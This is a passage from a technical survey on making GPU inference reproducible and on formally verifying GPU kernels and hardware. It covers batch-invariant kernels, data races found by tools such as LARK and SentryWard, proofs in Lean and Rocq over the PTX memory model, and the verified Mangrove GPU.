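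This can change whether an answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition math problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied on these problems, though small differences remained on other benchmarks.

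TAO proposes to settle near-ties between tokens with a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the alphabetically first candidate. This makes disagreement between GPUs rarer but can't rule it out. Suppose the rule applies to tokens within 0.01 of the top score. If one GPU computes a gap of 0.0099 and another computes 0.0101, only the first applies the rule, and they may still choose different tokens.

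A checker could instead accept any token whose exact score is within 2E of the highest, given the text so far. An error bound on the scores can guarantee that the model's choice passes this test, but many different texts would pass it too. A proof that the model never writes a certain sentence would have to cover all of them.

### The cost of forcing identical bits

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, these differences can arise because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The kernels choose how to split up their sums according to the size of the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. People often blame GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the article reports that this is rarely the cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every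 time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

This explanation has exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found an attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library that gave identical bits at only 30% of positions when the same process ran it twice. Switching to other kernels solved the problem.

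The number format matters most. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and counted how often the top token changed over 32,640 steps:

| Format | Typical change in the gap between the top two scores | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| 16-bit half precision | 0.011 | 45 |
| 32-bit | 0.000012 | 0 |

In a separate half-precision run, all 62 changes occurred where the gap was below 0.05. Testing can easily miss the effect. In BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at more than half the steps, while a batch of 32 changed nothing. With 512 tokens, none of the tested batch sizes made any difference.

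Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, so the results don't depend on it. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. They are slower, because the best way to split a sum for a large batch leaves much of the GPU idle for a small one. In Gond and colleagues' tests, the deterministic mode of the serving program SGLang reduced throughput by 24–36%.

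Several groups have found methods that need less computation. Gond and colleagues generate tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, recompute them in groups of fixed size, and discard any that don't match. They check only requests that need reproducible output. *MarginGate* (2026) restricts the recomputation further, to steps where the top scores are close. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the kernels always split the sums in the same way. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and holds constant the few settings through which the batch affects which kernel runs.

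| Source and measurement | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant mode | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, time for 1,000 answers | 26 s | 42 s | – |
| Gond and colleagues, tokens per second when 1 of 11 requests must be reproducible | 931 | 415 | 911 |
| Zhao and colleagues, time for one step with 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 32.6 ms |
| Xin and colleagues, time per token relative to ordinary kernels | 1 | 1.67–10.3 | 1.04–1.17 |

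The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and hardware differ, but they suggest that a large slowdown is avoidable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports minimal overhead from replacing NVIDIA's cuBLAS with batch-invariant kernels written for that model.

All of this works only within one fixed setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical bits after fixing the GPU model, the software, the number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. Changing the batch size could still alter a request's result, but changing the content of the other requests never did. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 with half precision on a small model. Repeated runs in the same format produced identical texts, but the two formats produced the same text for only 41% of prompts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a verifier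 with the same setup can rerun the model and require an identical result, whereas real services mix GPU types and software.

An exact rerun, where possible, leaves an attacker no tolerance to exploit and needs no error bound or circuit model. But it establishes only that two machines agree, and two GPUs with the same design error would also agree. It also doesn't reveal how the arithmetic works. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different tensor-core instructions may add their terms in different orders. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by always using the same instruction, but a proof that has to predict the exact text would still need a model of how that instruction rounds.

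## Machine-checked proofs of GPU kernels

All the error bounds so far assume that the GPU kernel adds up the right numbers. The dot-product contract, for example, requires the kernel to use each of the n products exactly once. If two threads interfere, the kernel can break this condition, and its result can then be wrong by any amount, however accurately the chip rounds. Since late 2025, several groups have built systems that prove from a kernel's code that this cannot happen. The systems differ mainly in what they assume without proof.

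### A missing barrier

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a kernel of about 300 lines of PTX that a language model wrote to multiply two matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each entry of the result is a sum of 256 products. A warp of 32 threads computes one tile of the result in 16 rounds, adding 16 products to each entry per round:

1. The threads copy the next slab of A and B from the GPU's main memory into shared memory, a small, fast memory that all threads of a block can use.
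2. The threads load values from shared memory into their registers, including values that other threads copied.
3. The tensor cores multiply the values and add the products to the running totals.

Step 1 of the next round overwrites the slab that step 2 has just read, so the kernel needs a barrier at the end of each round, an instruction that makes each thread wait until all the others reach it. Without the barrier, a fast thread can start copying the next slab while a slow one is still reading the current one. If the entries of A are all 1 in the current slab and all 1,000 in the next, the slow thread may use 1,000 where it should use 1, an error that no bound based on the unit roundoff covers.

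A data race occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and no synchronisation fixes the order. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) discusses GPUVerify, an earlier tool that proved only the absence of data races because such a narrow property was easier to prove automatically.

Testing is a poor way to find this bug. On a given GPU, the threads of a warp may always finish loading before any of them starts to copy again, in which case the kernel passes every test. The PTX specification doesn't guarantee that order, so the kernel could fail on another GPU.

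Expert programmers make the same kind of mistake. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 189 kernel configurations (kernels with fixed array sizes and launch settings) from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. Its tool verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. The other 20 included 17 with control flow that the tool doesn't support, two that gave wrong results on some permitted inputs, and one that exceeded the analysis budget.

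Some of the 64 reports may be harmless, but developers have confirmed and fixed errors in several libraries. One was in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels, where two groups of threads exchanged values through a buffer and then reused the buffer without a barrier. The kernel passed all 1,534 tests. When Wu and colleagues inserted a delay before one group's last read, 637 tests gave wrong outputs. With the missing barrier added, all 1,534 passed despite the delay.

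The code for an example kernel in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations, allows a block of memory to be freed before a read from it has finished. NVIDIA's current compiler inserts the missing wait, so the compiled program is correct, but a later version might not.

A kernel can also have a barrier that opens too early. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a dedicated unit copies data while the threads do other work, and a barrier counts the bytes still to come and opens when the count reaches zero. Suppose a thread adds A's bytes to the count and starts copying A, then does the same for B. If the copy of A finishes before B's bytes are added, the count reaches zero and the barrier opens before B has arrived. If B's bytes are added sooner, the barrier works correctly. SentryWard rules out this bug by checking that the count cannot reach zero until all the updates for that round have happened.

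SentryWard then checks that barriers and program order put every pair of conflicting accesses in a definite order. If they do, the result can't depend on timing, and the tool can reduce each output to a formula and compare it with a PyTorch program. For sums, it checks that the kernel includes each term exactly once, as the dot-product contract requires.

### Which values a read can return

A proof that one memory access comes before another needs a definition of "before", because GPU threads don't share a single timeline and a value that one thread writes can take time to reach the others. That definition is part of a memory consistency model, the set of rules for which values a read may return. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) gives the official definition for NVIDIA GPUs in formal terms.

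Suppose x starts at 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads go through a barrier, and thread 1 then reads x. The write comes before thread 0 arrives at the barrier, which comes before thread 1 leaves the barrier, which comes before the read. The write is therefore ordered before the read, so under the causality rule the read must return 1. Without the barrier, the write and the read are unordered, and the read may return 0.

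Other rules order the writes to each location and prevent another write from occurring during an atomic operation, such as adding 1 to a shared counter. Synchronisation also has a scope, the set of threads it applies to, such as one block or the whole GPU. Two instructions synchronise only if each lies within the other's scope. A program can therefore have synchronisation instructions everywhere it needs them and still contain a race because the scope of one is too narrow.

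Lustig and colleagues also gave a machine-checked proof in Coq (now called Rocq) that a standard translation of C++'s synchronisation operations into PTX is correct for programs of any size. NVIDIA's *Atomics Application Binary Interface*, a document for compiler writers, cites this proof. A later paper, *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model*, extends the model to units such as tensor cores that access memory in their own way.

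These results relate one specification to another. They don't establish that any GPU follows the PTX model, because that also depends on the compiler and the hardware. Lustig and colleagues list fixing bugs in earlier generations as their first reason for creating a new model.

### A model of PTX programs in Lean

The 2019 model's rules determine whether a finished list of reads and writes is allowed, but they don't describe how a program produces that list. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) adds that description.

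In their model, each thread runs on its own. Whenever it needs something from outside, such as the contents of a memory location, it takes the next value from a list called an oracle. Once the oracle is fixed, so is everything the thread does, including which branches it takes and how often it repeats a loop. The oracle can initially contain any values at all. The model then combines the reads and writes of all the threads, and keeps only the consistent executions, which meet three conditions:

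- Each read gets its value from an actual write or from the initial contents of memory. The model relaxes this condition for reads involved in a race.
- The reads and writes obey the rules of the PTX memory model, apart from two that Koska and colleagues leave out. Leaving them out allows more executions, so it can make a proof harder but not wrong.
- Barriers, asynchronous copies and similar operations follow their own rules.

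In the example with x, an oracle might give thread 1 the value 7. No thread wrote 7, so the model discards that execution. It also discards executions in which thread 1 reads the old value, 0, because the causality rule forbids it. In every remaining execution, thread 1 reads 1. Without a barrier, the read and the write race, and the result cannot be proved to be 1.

Tensor-core results also come from the oracle. For the Hopper generation's matrix instruction, the model sets them equal to the matrix product only if the program has synchronised as the PTX documentation requires. Otherwise they could be anything. This is in effect a contract for a single instruction, and the proof about the kernel has to show that the contract's assumptions hold.

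A correctness theorem covers every consistent execution in which all threads finish. Koska and colleagues also prove that at least one such execution exists, because an error in the model that excluded all executions would make any theorem about them true. They proved the following kernels correct:

| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| ax + b for every entry of a vector | 18 | 1,077 |
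| Matrix multiplication, one thread per entry | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix multiplication, Ampere tensor cores | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix multiplication, Hopper tensor cores | 98 | 16,973 |
| FlashAttention, one thread per entry | 67 | 2,045 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, three kernels in sequence | 120 | 5,722 |
| Two blocks that take jobs from a shared counter | 15 | 876 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 |

The last kernel is the smallest, but automatic tools such as SentryWard can't handle it because each block's job depends on a number it reads from a counter while running. Either block may get either job. The proof shows that the two blocks always get different numbers, so each job gets done once.

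The proofs average about 75 lines per instruction, and the Hopper kernel's proof averages 173. At the overall average, the 300-line kernel in Zhang and colleagues' example would need more than 20,000 lines of proof. Language models helped write the proofs, so length matters less than it would for human provers. But these kernels are also easy. Koska and colleagues wrote them by hand to keep them simple, and the FlashAttention kernel uses no tensor cores.

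### What the PTX proofs assume

The theorems treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so they don't cover rounding or overflow. They also don't prove that a kernel finishes. A thread may wait in a loop for a signal from another thread, and they cover only the runs in which that signal arrives. Koska and colleagues argue that the lack of a termination proof is the less serious gap, since an operator can detect a hung kernel and restart it, while a wrong result can spread unnoticed through a training run.

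The theorems also assume that the kernel never does anything for which the PTX specification leaves the behaviour undefined, such as reading from a misaligned address. Checking the kernel line by line is not enough to prove this, because the compiler may reorder reads and writes. Suppose x and y start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, does something undefined if the value is 1, and then writes 1 to y. Thread 1 reads y and copies the value to x. In the order written, the program is safe, because x can become 1 only after thread 0 has read x and written to y. But if the compiler moves the write to y ahead of the read of x, thread 1 can copy the 1 into x before thread 0 reads it, and thread 0 then does something undefined.

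To rule this out, a proof would have to cover every rearrangement the compiler could make. Koska and colleagues have no precise description of what NVIDIA's assembler may do with a program that can reach undefined behaviour.

They suggest modelling SASS, the machine code, instead. SASS already includes all the assembler's changes, and the GPU issues its instructions in order, without guessing which way a branch will go. A proof could therefore follow a run up to its first undefined step and show that no run ever reaches such a step. But NVIDIA has not fully documented SASS, so outsiders would have to work out the missing details from experiments, as they did for the arithmetic of tensor cores.

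For now, the proofs apply to a real GPU only if NVIDIA's assembler and hardware implement PTX correctly. They also depend on Koska and colleagues' reading of the documentation. Where the documentation is ambiguous, their model allows more behaviours, so that a doubtful reading prevents a proof rather than producing a false one.

### LARK's proofs and what they rest on

LARK accepts fewer kinds of kernel than the PTX model does, but it automates the proofs. Its input is a PyTorch program and a kernel in PTX, CUDA or HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). Language-model agents try to prove in Lean that the program and the kernel compute the same function. Lean checks every step, so an agent's mistake can only make a proof fail.

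LARK's machine model represents the whole GPU as one state, which contains all the memories and every thread's registers and position in the program. Each instruction changes this state in a defined way. Reading a location that has no defined value counts as a fault, and LARK provides no theorem for a kernel that can fault.

A real GPU runs many threads at once, in an order that nobody can predict. The model avoids this difficulty by running them one after another from each barrier to the next. For kernels without races, this gives the same result as any other order. For each kernel, LARK therefore has to prove three things:

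1. Between two consecutive barriers, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes.
2. A more readable version of the kernel, which an agent has reorganised into loops, does exactly the same as the original instructions.
3. The output of that version equals the output of the PyTorch program for every input.

If the barrier is missing from the matrix multiplication, the first of these proofs fails. One thread stores part of the next slab in the same memory cell from which another loads part of the current one, with no barrier between the two accesses. LARK reports the two threads and the cell. It also proves that each kernel finishes within a fixed number of steps, which the PTX model doesn't do.

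Zhang and colleagues tested the definition of each instruction against real GPUs. A program runs the instruction on random inputs and special cases, such as zero and powers of two, and compares the GPU's results with those of the Lean definition. The tests exposed one serious error. The Lean definition of an approximate exponential computed e^x, but the GPU instruction computes 2^x. With the wrong definition, Lean could have accepted a proof for a kernel that gives wrong answers.

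Like Shi's calibration of tensor cores, these tests leave doubt about untested inputs. The model uses exact real numbers, so the tests allow for rounding differences and don't check how a tensor core truncates.

The remaining assumptions are the same for every kernel, and LARK lists them with each result. One is that race-free threads give the same result in any order, a well-known theorem that Zhang and colleagues take from the literature and have not proved in Lean for their model. An agent wrote the Lean version of each PyTorch program, and only tests support the claim that it matches the original.

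### Ten production kernels

On a benchmark of kernels written by language models, an agent using GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operator kernels in PTX. Across PTX and CUDA, each successful proof cost about $73. Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combine several operators. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately broke 42 verified kernels, for example by removing a barrier or changing a loop limit, and LARK rejected all of them.

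Zhang and colleagues then picked ten kernels at random from open-source software for language models. LARK verified nine and found a race in the tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c. In the kernel's last pass, one thread reads a cell of the output array that another thread writes, with no barrier between the read and the write. The kernel discards the value it read, so the output is correct and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. LARK rejects the kernel anyway because LARK's rule depends only on which cells the threads access. The kernel passed after a one-line change that avoids the unnecessary read.

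None of the ten proofs covered the exact code the projects publish. Zhang and colleagues first rewrote each kernel into a form LARK could read, and for eight of the nine verified kernels this changed what the code does. Some changes were minor, such as using 32-bit instead of 64-bit indices. But one kernel multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits, and the verified version leaves out the step that unpacks them.

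LARK rejects kernels that use asynchronous copies, the newest matrix instructions, atomic operations or bfloat16 numbers, which rules out many of the fastest current kernels. For example, 142 of the 189 configurations in the SentryWard study use byte-counting barriers, which LARK doesn't support.

LARK's use of exact arithmetic is another serious limit. Subtracting the largest score in a softmax makes no difference over the reals but prevents overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, so LARK could verify a kernel that skips this step and overflows. Zhang and colleagues rely on ordinary tests to catch such failures.

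A verified kernel may also write outside its arrays. LARK's memories are unbounded, so the model lets a kernel use any address. The proof covers races and the contents of the output arrays, but anyone who needs memory safety has to prove it separately.

### Proofs about 32-bit numbers

VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, proves memory safety. It gives each memory location one unit of permission. A thread needs the whole unit to write to the location but only part of it to read, so several threads can read a location at once, but none can write to it while another has access. The programmer must write annotations stating how the threads divide the permissions, and VerCors checks that every access has permission and stays within its array.

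*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these annotations. Its test set was the single-operator problems of KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write CUDA kernels to replace PyTorch programs. The system proved 74% of the kernels free of races and illegal memory accesses. It proved that 14% compute the right function, all of which treat each number separately. These proofs use integers or real numbers, and a person has to check one of the translation steps by hand.

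In one of the kernels, several blocks wrote to the same cells whenever the array's length was not a multiple of four. The kernel had passed its tests, and NVIDIA's race detector missed the problem.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a similar system that reasons directly about 32-bit floating-point numbers. A language model writes a CUDA kernel, and a fixed program translates it into Lean. The system then tries to prove that every entry of the output exactly equals the corresponding entry of TorchLean's definition. VerCors checks the CUDA code for races and illegal accesses. For simple kernels, this comes close to proving the bit-for-bit agreement that TorchLean has to assume.

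IEEE 754 doesn't fix the rounding of functions such as exp, so Browne and colleagues leave exp uninterpreted. Their proof treats it as some function from 32-bit numbers to 32-bit numbers and assumes nothing else about it. This is enough for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), because the kernel and the definition both apply exp to the same number and then do the same addition and division. They therefore agree whatever exp does.

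The method correctly distinguishes exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) from the original formula, although the two are equal over the reals. At x = 100, exp(x) overflows to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN, while the original formula gives 1. The system also rejected a kernel that called a faster, less accurate exponential, because that function has its own symbol.

An equality proved this way carries over to real hardware only if both sides use the same exponential function. They do when the PyTorch reference and the kernel run on the same GPU and call the same library routine, but they may not when the reference runs on a CPU.

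Reasoning about 32-bit floating-point numbers also catches errors that don't exist in real arithmetic. One kernel computed ReLU by replacing y with 0 if y < 0. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal. The test −0 < 0 is false, so the kernel returned −0 where the definition gives +0. The difference rarely matters, although dividing 1 by the two zeros gives infinities of opposite sign. The system rejected the kernel, and the language model eventually corrected it.

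Another kernel found each row's largest score with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, while PyTorch's version passes NaN on. The kernel could therefore have hidden a failure in an earlier step.

Browne and colleagues tried 30 KernelBench problems with two language models, allowing five attempts at each:

| Language model | Proved equal to the definition | Proved safe | Both for the same kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
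| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The last column matters most, because the translation into Lean replaces the parallel threads with a sequential program and assumes that the kernel has no races. If VerCors can't confirm that there are no races, the proof of equality covers only the sequential version. Opus 5 had eight such cases, seven of them matrix multiplications, with or without further steps. These kernels may still be correct, since in one earlier attempt VerCors rejected a safe kernel until the language model stated the sizes of the arrays.

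For matrix multiplication, exact equality also rules out faster kernels that regroup the additions, as it does in TorchLean's bit-for-bit contract.

### Where the trust boundaries lie

Another system, VOLTA, compares two kernels directly. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. For a well-defined class of kernels it is complete, meaning it can always settle whether the two are equivalent. According to Zhang and colleagues, VOLTA's reference is itself a PTX kernel that has to be correct, no proof assistant has checked VOLTA's method, and its evaluation covered only the first two blocks of each kernel. The method therefore has to assume all the other blocks behave alike.

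All six systems trust the GPU and the tools that compile the kernel for it. The table shows the main things that each one trusts in addition:

| System | Code it analyses | Numbers | Also trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA, Driscoll and colleagues | PTX | Reals | The reference kernel and the checker |
| ProofWright, Chatterjee and colleagues | CUDA | Integers or reals | VerCors and a manual check |
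| Browne and colleagues | CUDA | 32-bit, with exp uninterpreted | The translator into Lean, VerCors and an SMT solver |
| LARK, Zhang and colleagues | PTX, CUDA, HIP | Reals | Instruction definitions tested on GPUs |
| SentryWard, Wu and colleagues | PTX | Reals | The tool, and a simplified memory model in which writes become visible at once |
| Koska and colleagues | PTX | Reals | Absence of undefined behaviour, and their reading of the documentation |

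None of the six proves a bound on the rounding error of a tensor-core kernel. Combining a proof over the reals with the dot-product bound isn't enough, because a kernel may add a huge constant to a sum and subtract it again, which is harmless over the reals but not in floating point. SentryWard's check that each product occurs exactly once is part of what is needed. A complete proof would also have to show that the kernel does nothing else to the sum, and then apply a bound that accounts for how tensor cores truncate.

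These results partly weaken the contract position, because we can't safely assume that a vendor's kernel meets its error bound. Even NVIDIA's CUTLASS contained synchronisation errors, which its developers later confirmed and fixed. An operator contract therefore needs a proof about the kernel underneath it, and that proof needs a model of individual instructions and memory. It doesn't need a model of the circuit, because all the races described here are visible in CUDA or PTX. A model at that level is enough to find them or to prove that a kernel has none.

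Defenders of the silicon-level position can reply that the instruction model is another contract, this time about NVIDIA's compiler and chips. The CUTLASS kernel that works only because the compiler adds a wait shows that the program on the GPU can differ from the program in the proof. The difference helped in that case, but a compiler bug could also remove a wait that the kernel needs, and none of these proofs would detect it. Checking the compiled code would require a full definition of SASS, and proving that the chip follows that definition would require its RTL, which NVIDIA keeps secret.

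## Mangrove: a GPU proved correct down to its hardware design

Lee (2026), in *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, a master's thesis at MIT, presents a small GPU called Mangrove, whose circuit design is public, and proves that the circuit follows its instruction set. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the proof. Earlier models of GPU programs, including the PTX models in the previous section, start from an abstract machine and assume that some circuit behaves like it.

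Mangrove's instruction set is RISC-V, an open standard for processors, plus six scheduling instructions from Vortex, an open-source GPU. These start new warps, switch threads on and off, split and rejoin warps, and make warps wait at a barrier. The number of warps and the number of threads per warp are parameters of the design, and the proof holds whenever both are powers of two greater than one. The proof therefore applies to a family of chips, which partly answers the objection that each new GPU would need a new model.

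### What the main theorem guarantees

The host is the ordinary processor that sends work to the GPU. It uploads data, loads and starts a kernel, repeatedly checks whether the GPU has finished, and downloads the results. Lee's main theorem covers only this exchange, not what happens inside the GPU.

To apply the theorem, the user proves for each kernel in a sequence that if the memory meets a precondition when the kernel starts, it meets a postcondition when the kernel ends. The user also shows that whatever one kernel leaves in memory, together with the host's next upload, meets the next kernel's precondition. The theorem then guarantees that every value the host downloads after a kernel is one that the kernel's postcondition allows.

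Lee proves this by refinement. The proof pairs each hardware state with specification states, and shows that the specification can match every step the hardware takes and return the same answers to the host. The relation still holds when modules are combined into a larger one, so Lee could prove the modules separately.

Refinement of this kind restricts which outputs the hardware can produce but doesn't require it to produce any. A GPU that reported "not ready" forever would satisfy the theorem. A user can prove that a kernel terminates according to the instruction set, but the theorem doesn't extend that guarantee to the circuit.

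Lee wrote the proved design in a small hardware language inside Rocq. A verified compiler turns the design into a netlist of registers and the logic that updates them. The proof therefore reaches the register-transfer level, which NVIDIA keeps secret for its own chips.

### Separate specifications for the core and the memory

Mangrove's core starts new instructions while earlier ones wait for memory, and independent instructions can finish out of order. Lee's specification of the core instead executes one instruction at a time, which is easier to reason about, and contains no pipeline and no record of which registers are busy.

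A load can't finish until the memory returns a value, so Lee's specification continues with every possible value at once. Its state is a tree in which each load has one branch per value. Suppose a warp loads from address 100, then from address 200, and then from whatever address the first load returned. The request for address 200 is the same in every branch, so the core may send it before the first value arrives. The core has to wait for that value before sending the third request, which differs from branch to branch. If a design error let the core send the third request early, using an old value from the register, the proof would fail.

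The memory has its own specification, and it and the core exchange only requests and answers. The core's specification assumes that the memory answers only when the core has sent a request. This is an assume-guarantee contract, like the ones for operators, so a proof that goes down to the circuit is also divided up by contracts. Because the core's proof doesn't depend on the memory's internals, Lee expects that someone could add a cache or more cores without redoing that proof.

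### Memory operations one at a time

The specification of the whole GPU runs one instruction at a time and may switch between warps in any order. This behaviour is called sequential consistency, and it is much easier to reason about than real hardware, where one request can overtake another. Lee gives an example with two warps, one memory address, and a scratch register that both warps can use:

- Warp 0 loads from the address, then writes to the scratch register.
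- Warp 1 reads the scratch register, then stores a value at the address.

On Mangrove, even if warp 1 reads the value that warp 0 wrote, warp 0's load can return the value that warp 1 stored, because memory requests and register requests take different paths through the chip. This couldn't happen if the operations ran one at a time, since warp 0's load would have to come before warp 1's store.

The theorem excludes this case by treating it as a data race, which Lee defines as a warp writing to a register of this kind while more than one warp is active. If a kernel can cause a data race, the specification allows any behaviour from that point on, so it is impossible to prove a useful theorem about the kernel. For kernels that can't, Lee proves that the hardware produces only results that some one-at-a-time order could produce.

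The data races in the previous section, which involve ordinary memory cells, don't count as races in Mangrove, because it has a single memory and each warp's requests reach it in program order. If a matrix multiplication kernel lacked a barrier between two warps, the hardware would still follow some one-at-a-time order. Some of those orders could give a wrong result, and a correctness proof has to cover all of them, so this kernel couldn't be proved correct.

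Lee's rule is stricter than the hardware requires. It forbids warps from passing values through these registers even when a barrier separates the write from the read, a case that Mangrove executes correctly. Programs normally write to the registers only before they start other warps, so the restriction rarely matters in practice.

### A kernel that adds two vectors

Lee tested the theorem on a complete kernel of 22 instructions, which adds two vectors A and B of length N and stores the result in C:

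1. The host starts one warp with a single active thread. The first two instructions switch on all T threads of the warp.
2. Five instructions load the addresses of A, B and C and the length N.
3. Two instructions prepare the loop. Each thread takes its own number as its first index i.
4. Four instructions compare i with N, switch off the threads whose index is too large, and either enter the loop body or leave the loop.
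5. Eight instructions load A[i] and B[i], add them, store the sum in C[i], increase i by T and jump back to the comparison.
6. The last instruction ends the warp.

With N = 6 and T = 4, the four threads first compute entries 0 to 3. In the second pass, threads 0 and 1 compute entries 4 and 5 while threads 2 and 3 are switched off. In the third pass, no thread has work left, so the hardware switches all of them back on and they leave the loop together.

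The precondition requires the arguments and the input vectors to be in memory at aligned addresses. The output must not overlap the inputs, and no two output entries may share an address. N + T must be at most 2^32, because otherwise an index could pass the largest 32-bit number, wrap around to a small one, and send the loop back to the start of the vector.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the kernel can reach. It covers the cases where the kernel has finished, where it is running at one of the 22 instructions, and where the warp is waiting in the scheduler after one of the two instructions that change which threads are active. For each of the 22 instructions, the invariant specifies the exact register contents and the set of active threads. It also specifies that A and B haven't changed and that every entry of C written so far is correct.

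To show that the kernel ends, Lee defines a measure made of three numbers and compares it as one compares words in a dictionary, so that the first number counts most:

- how far the first thread's index still has to go to pass N
- 92 minus the current position in the program, which falls with each instruction inside a pass
- 1 if the warp is waiting in the scheduler, and 0 if it is running

Every step lowers this measure, even a jump back to the start of the loop, which raises the second number but lowers the first. Since the measure can't fall forever, the kernel must stop.

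For each instruction, Lee then proves that a next step exists, that this step preserves the invariant and decreases the measure, and that nothing undefined can happen. When the loop ends, the correct part of C covers the whole vector, which gives the postcondition that C[i] = A[i] + B[i] for every i below N.

Up to this point, the proof covers only the instruction set. The main theorem extends it to the hardware, so any entry of C that the host downloads is the correct sum. The verified compiler then extends it to the netlist. A user who trusts Rocq has to read the precondition, the postcondition and the definitions behind the theorem, but not the pipeline or the scheduler.

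The example is easy. The entries are 32-bit integers, so nothing gets rounded, and the kernel uses only one warp, so it doesn't rely on the guarantee about race-free programs.

### Mangrove on an FPGA

Lee also ran Mangrove on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture, and compared it with Vortex. Mangrove ran at 125 MHz, about half Vortex's clock speed. The table shows the ratio of Mangrove's clock cycles to Vortex's on four benchmarks, with four threads per warp. Because Mangrove's clock is about half as fast, a ratio of about 0.5 means the two finish in the same time.

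| Benchmark | Main load | 8 warps | 16 warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| vecadd (vector addition) | Light | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| madmax | Arithmetic | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| mstress | Memory | 1.86 | 1.49 |
| sgemm (32-bit matrix multiplication) | Both | 2.34 | 1.14 |

Mangrove therefore keeps up with Vortex on arithmetic, but it would take two to five times as long for matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most for machine learning. Lee attributes the gap to Mangrove's lack of a data cache, which is unrelated to the proof. The comparison is rough because the Vortex figures come from a simulator and the Mangrove figures include an artificial delay of about 120 cycles for each access to main memory.

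The speed measurements come from an FPGA circuit that differs slightly from the proved one. Lee originally wrote Mangrove in Bluespec, a hardware language, and translated it into the Rocq version by hand. The FPGA ran the Bluespec original, compiled with the open-source Bluespec compiler, which nobody has verified. Lee also changed about ten lines of the scheduler so that Vortex's benchmark programs would run without modification. The verified compiler did generate a netlist for the proved circuit.

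Mangrove is also far simpler than a commercial GPU. It has one core and no data cache, while NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have more than a hundred cores and several levels of cache. Mangrove also has no matrix instructions, so it has no counterpart to a tensor core.

### The contract for the arithmetic

The proof also doesn't cover the arithmetic. Lee treats the arithmetic, floating-point and branch units as parameters, so the theorem holds whatever function each of them computes. The proof shows that the hardware gives the unit the right inputs for each active thread and puts the result in the right register. It doesn't show that the result is correct, so even the theorem about vector addition depends on an integer adder that Lee didn't verify.

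A kernel proof on Mangrove could show that a dot product of 4,096 floating-point terms adds each product exactly once, and in what order. The classical error bound would still depend on the assumption that the floating-point unit rounds each operation correctly. If the unit truncated its sums, as a V100's tensor core does, Lee's theorem would still hold, with "add" meaning truncated addition, but the error bound could be false.

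A proof down to the hardware design therefore still needs a numerical contract, but a much smaller one. TorchLean has to assume the result of an entire cuBLAS call, including what thousands of threads do to memory. On Mangrove, the assumption would cover a single operation on two 32-bit numbers, and engineers can prove a unit that small correct on its own.

### What end-to-end proofs caught in earlier processors

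Several groups had already verified CPUs together with the software that runs on them. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) connected CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to the team's own simple processor, Silver. One of the paper's theorems covers a word-counting program, from its specification down to the processor's description in Verilog, a standard hardware language. The theorem guarantees that the processor eventually outputs the right count or stops early because it has run out of memory.

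They also ran the compiler itself on Silver. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours on Silver, which has no pipeline and ran on an FPGA, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. They still had to trust the commercial tool that turned the Verilog into an FPGA configuration, the FPGA and its memory chips, and some code that connected the processor to them.

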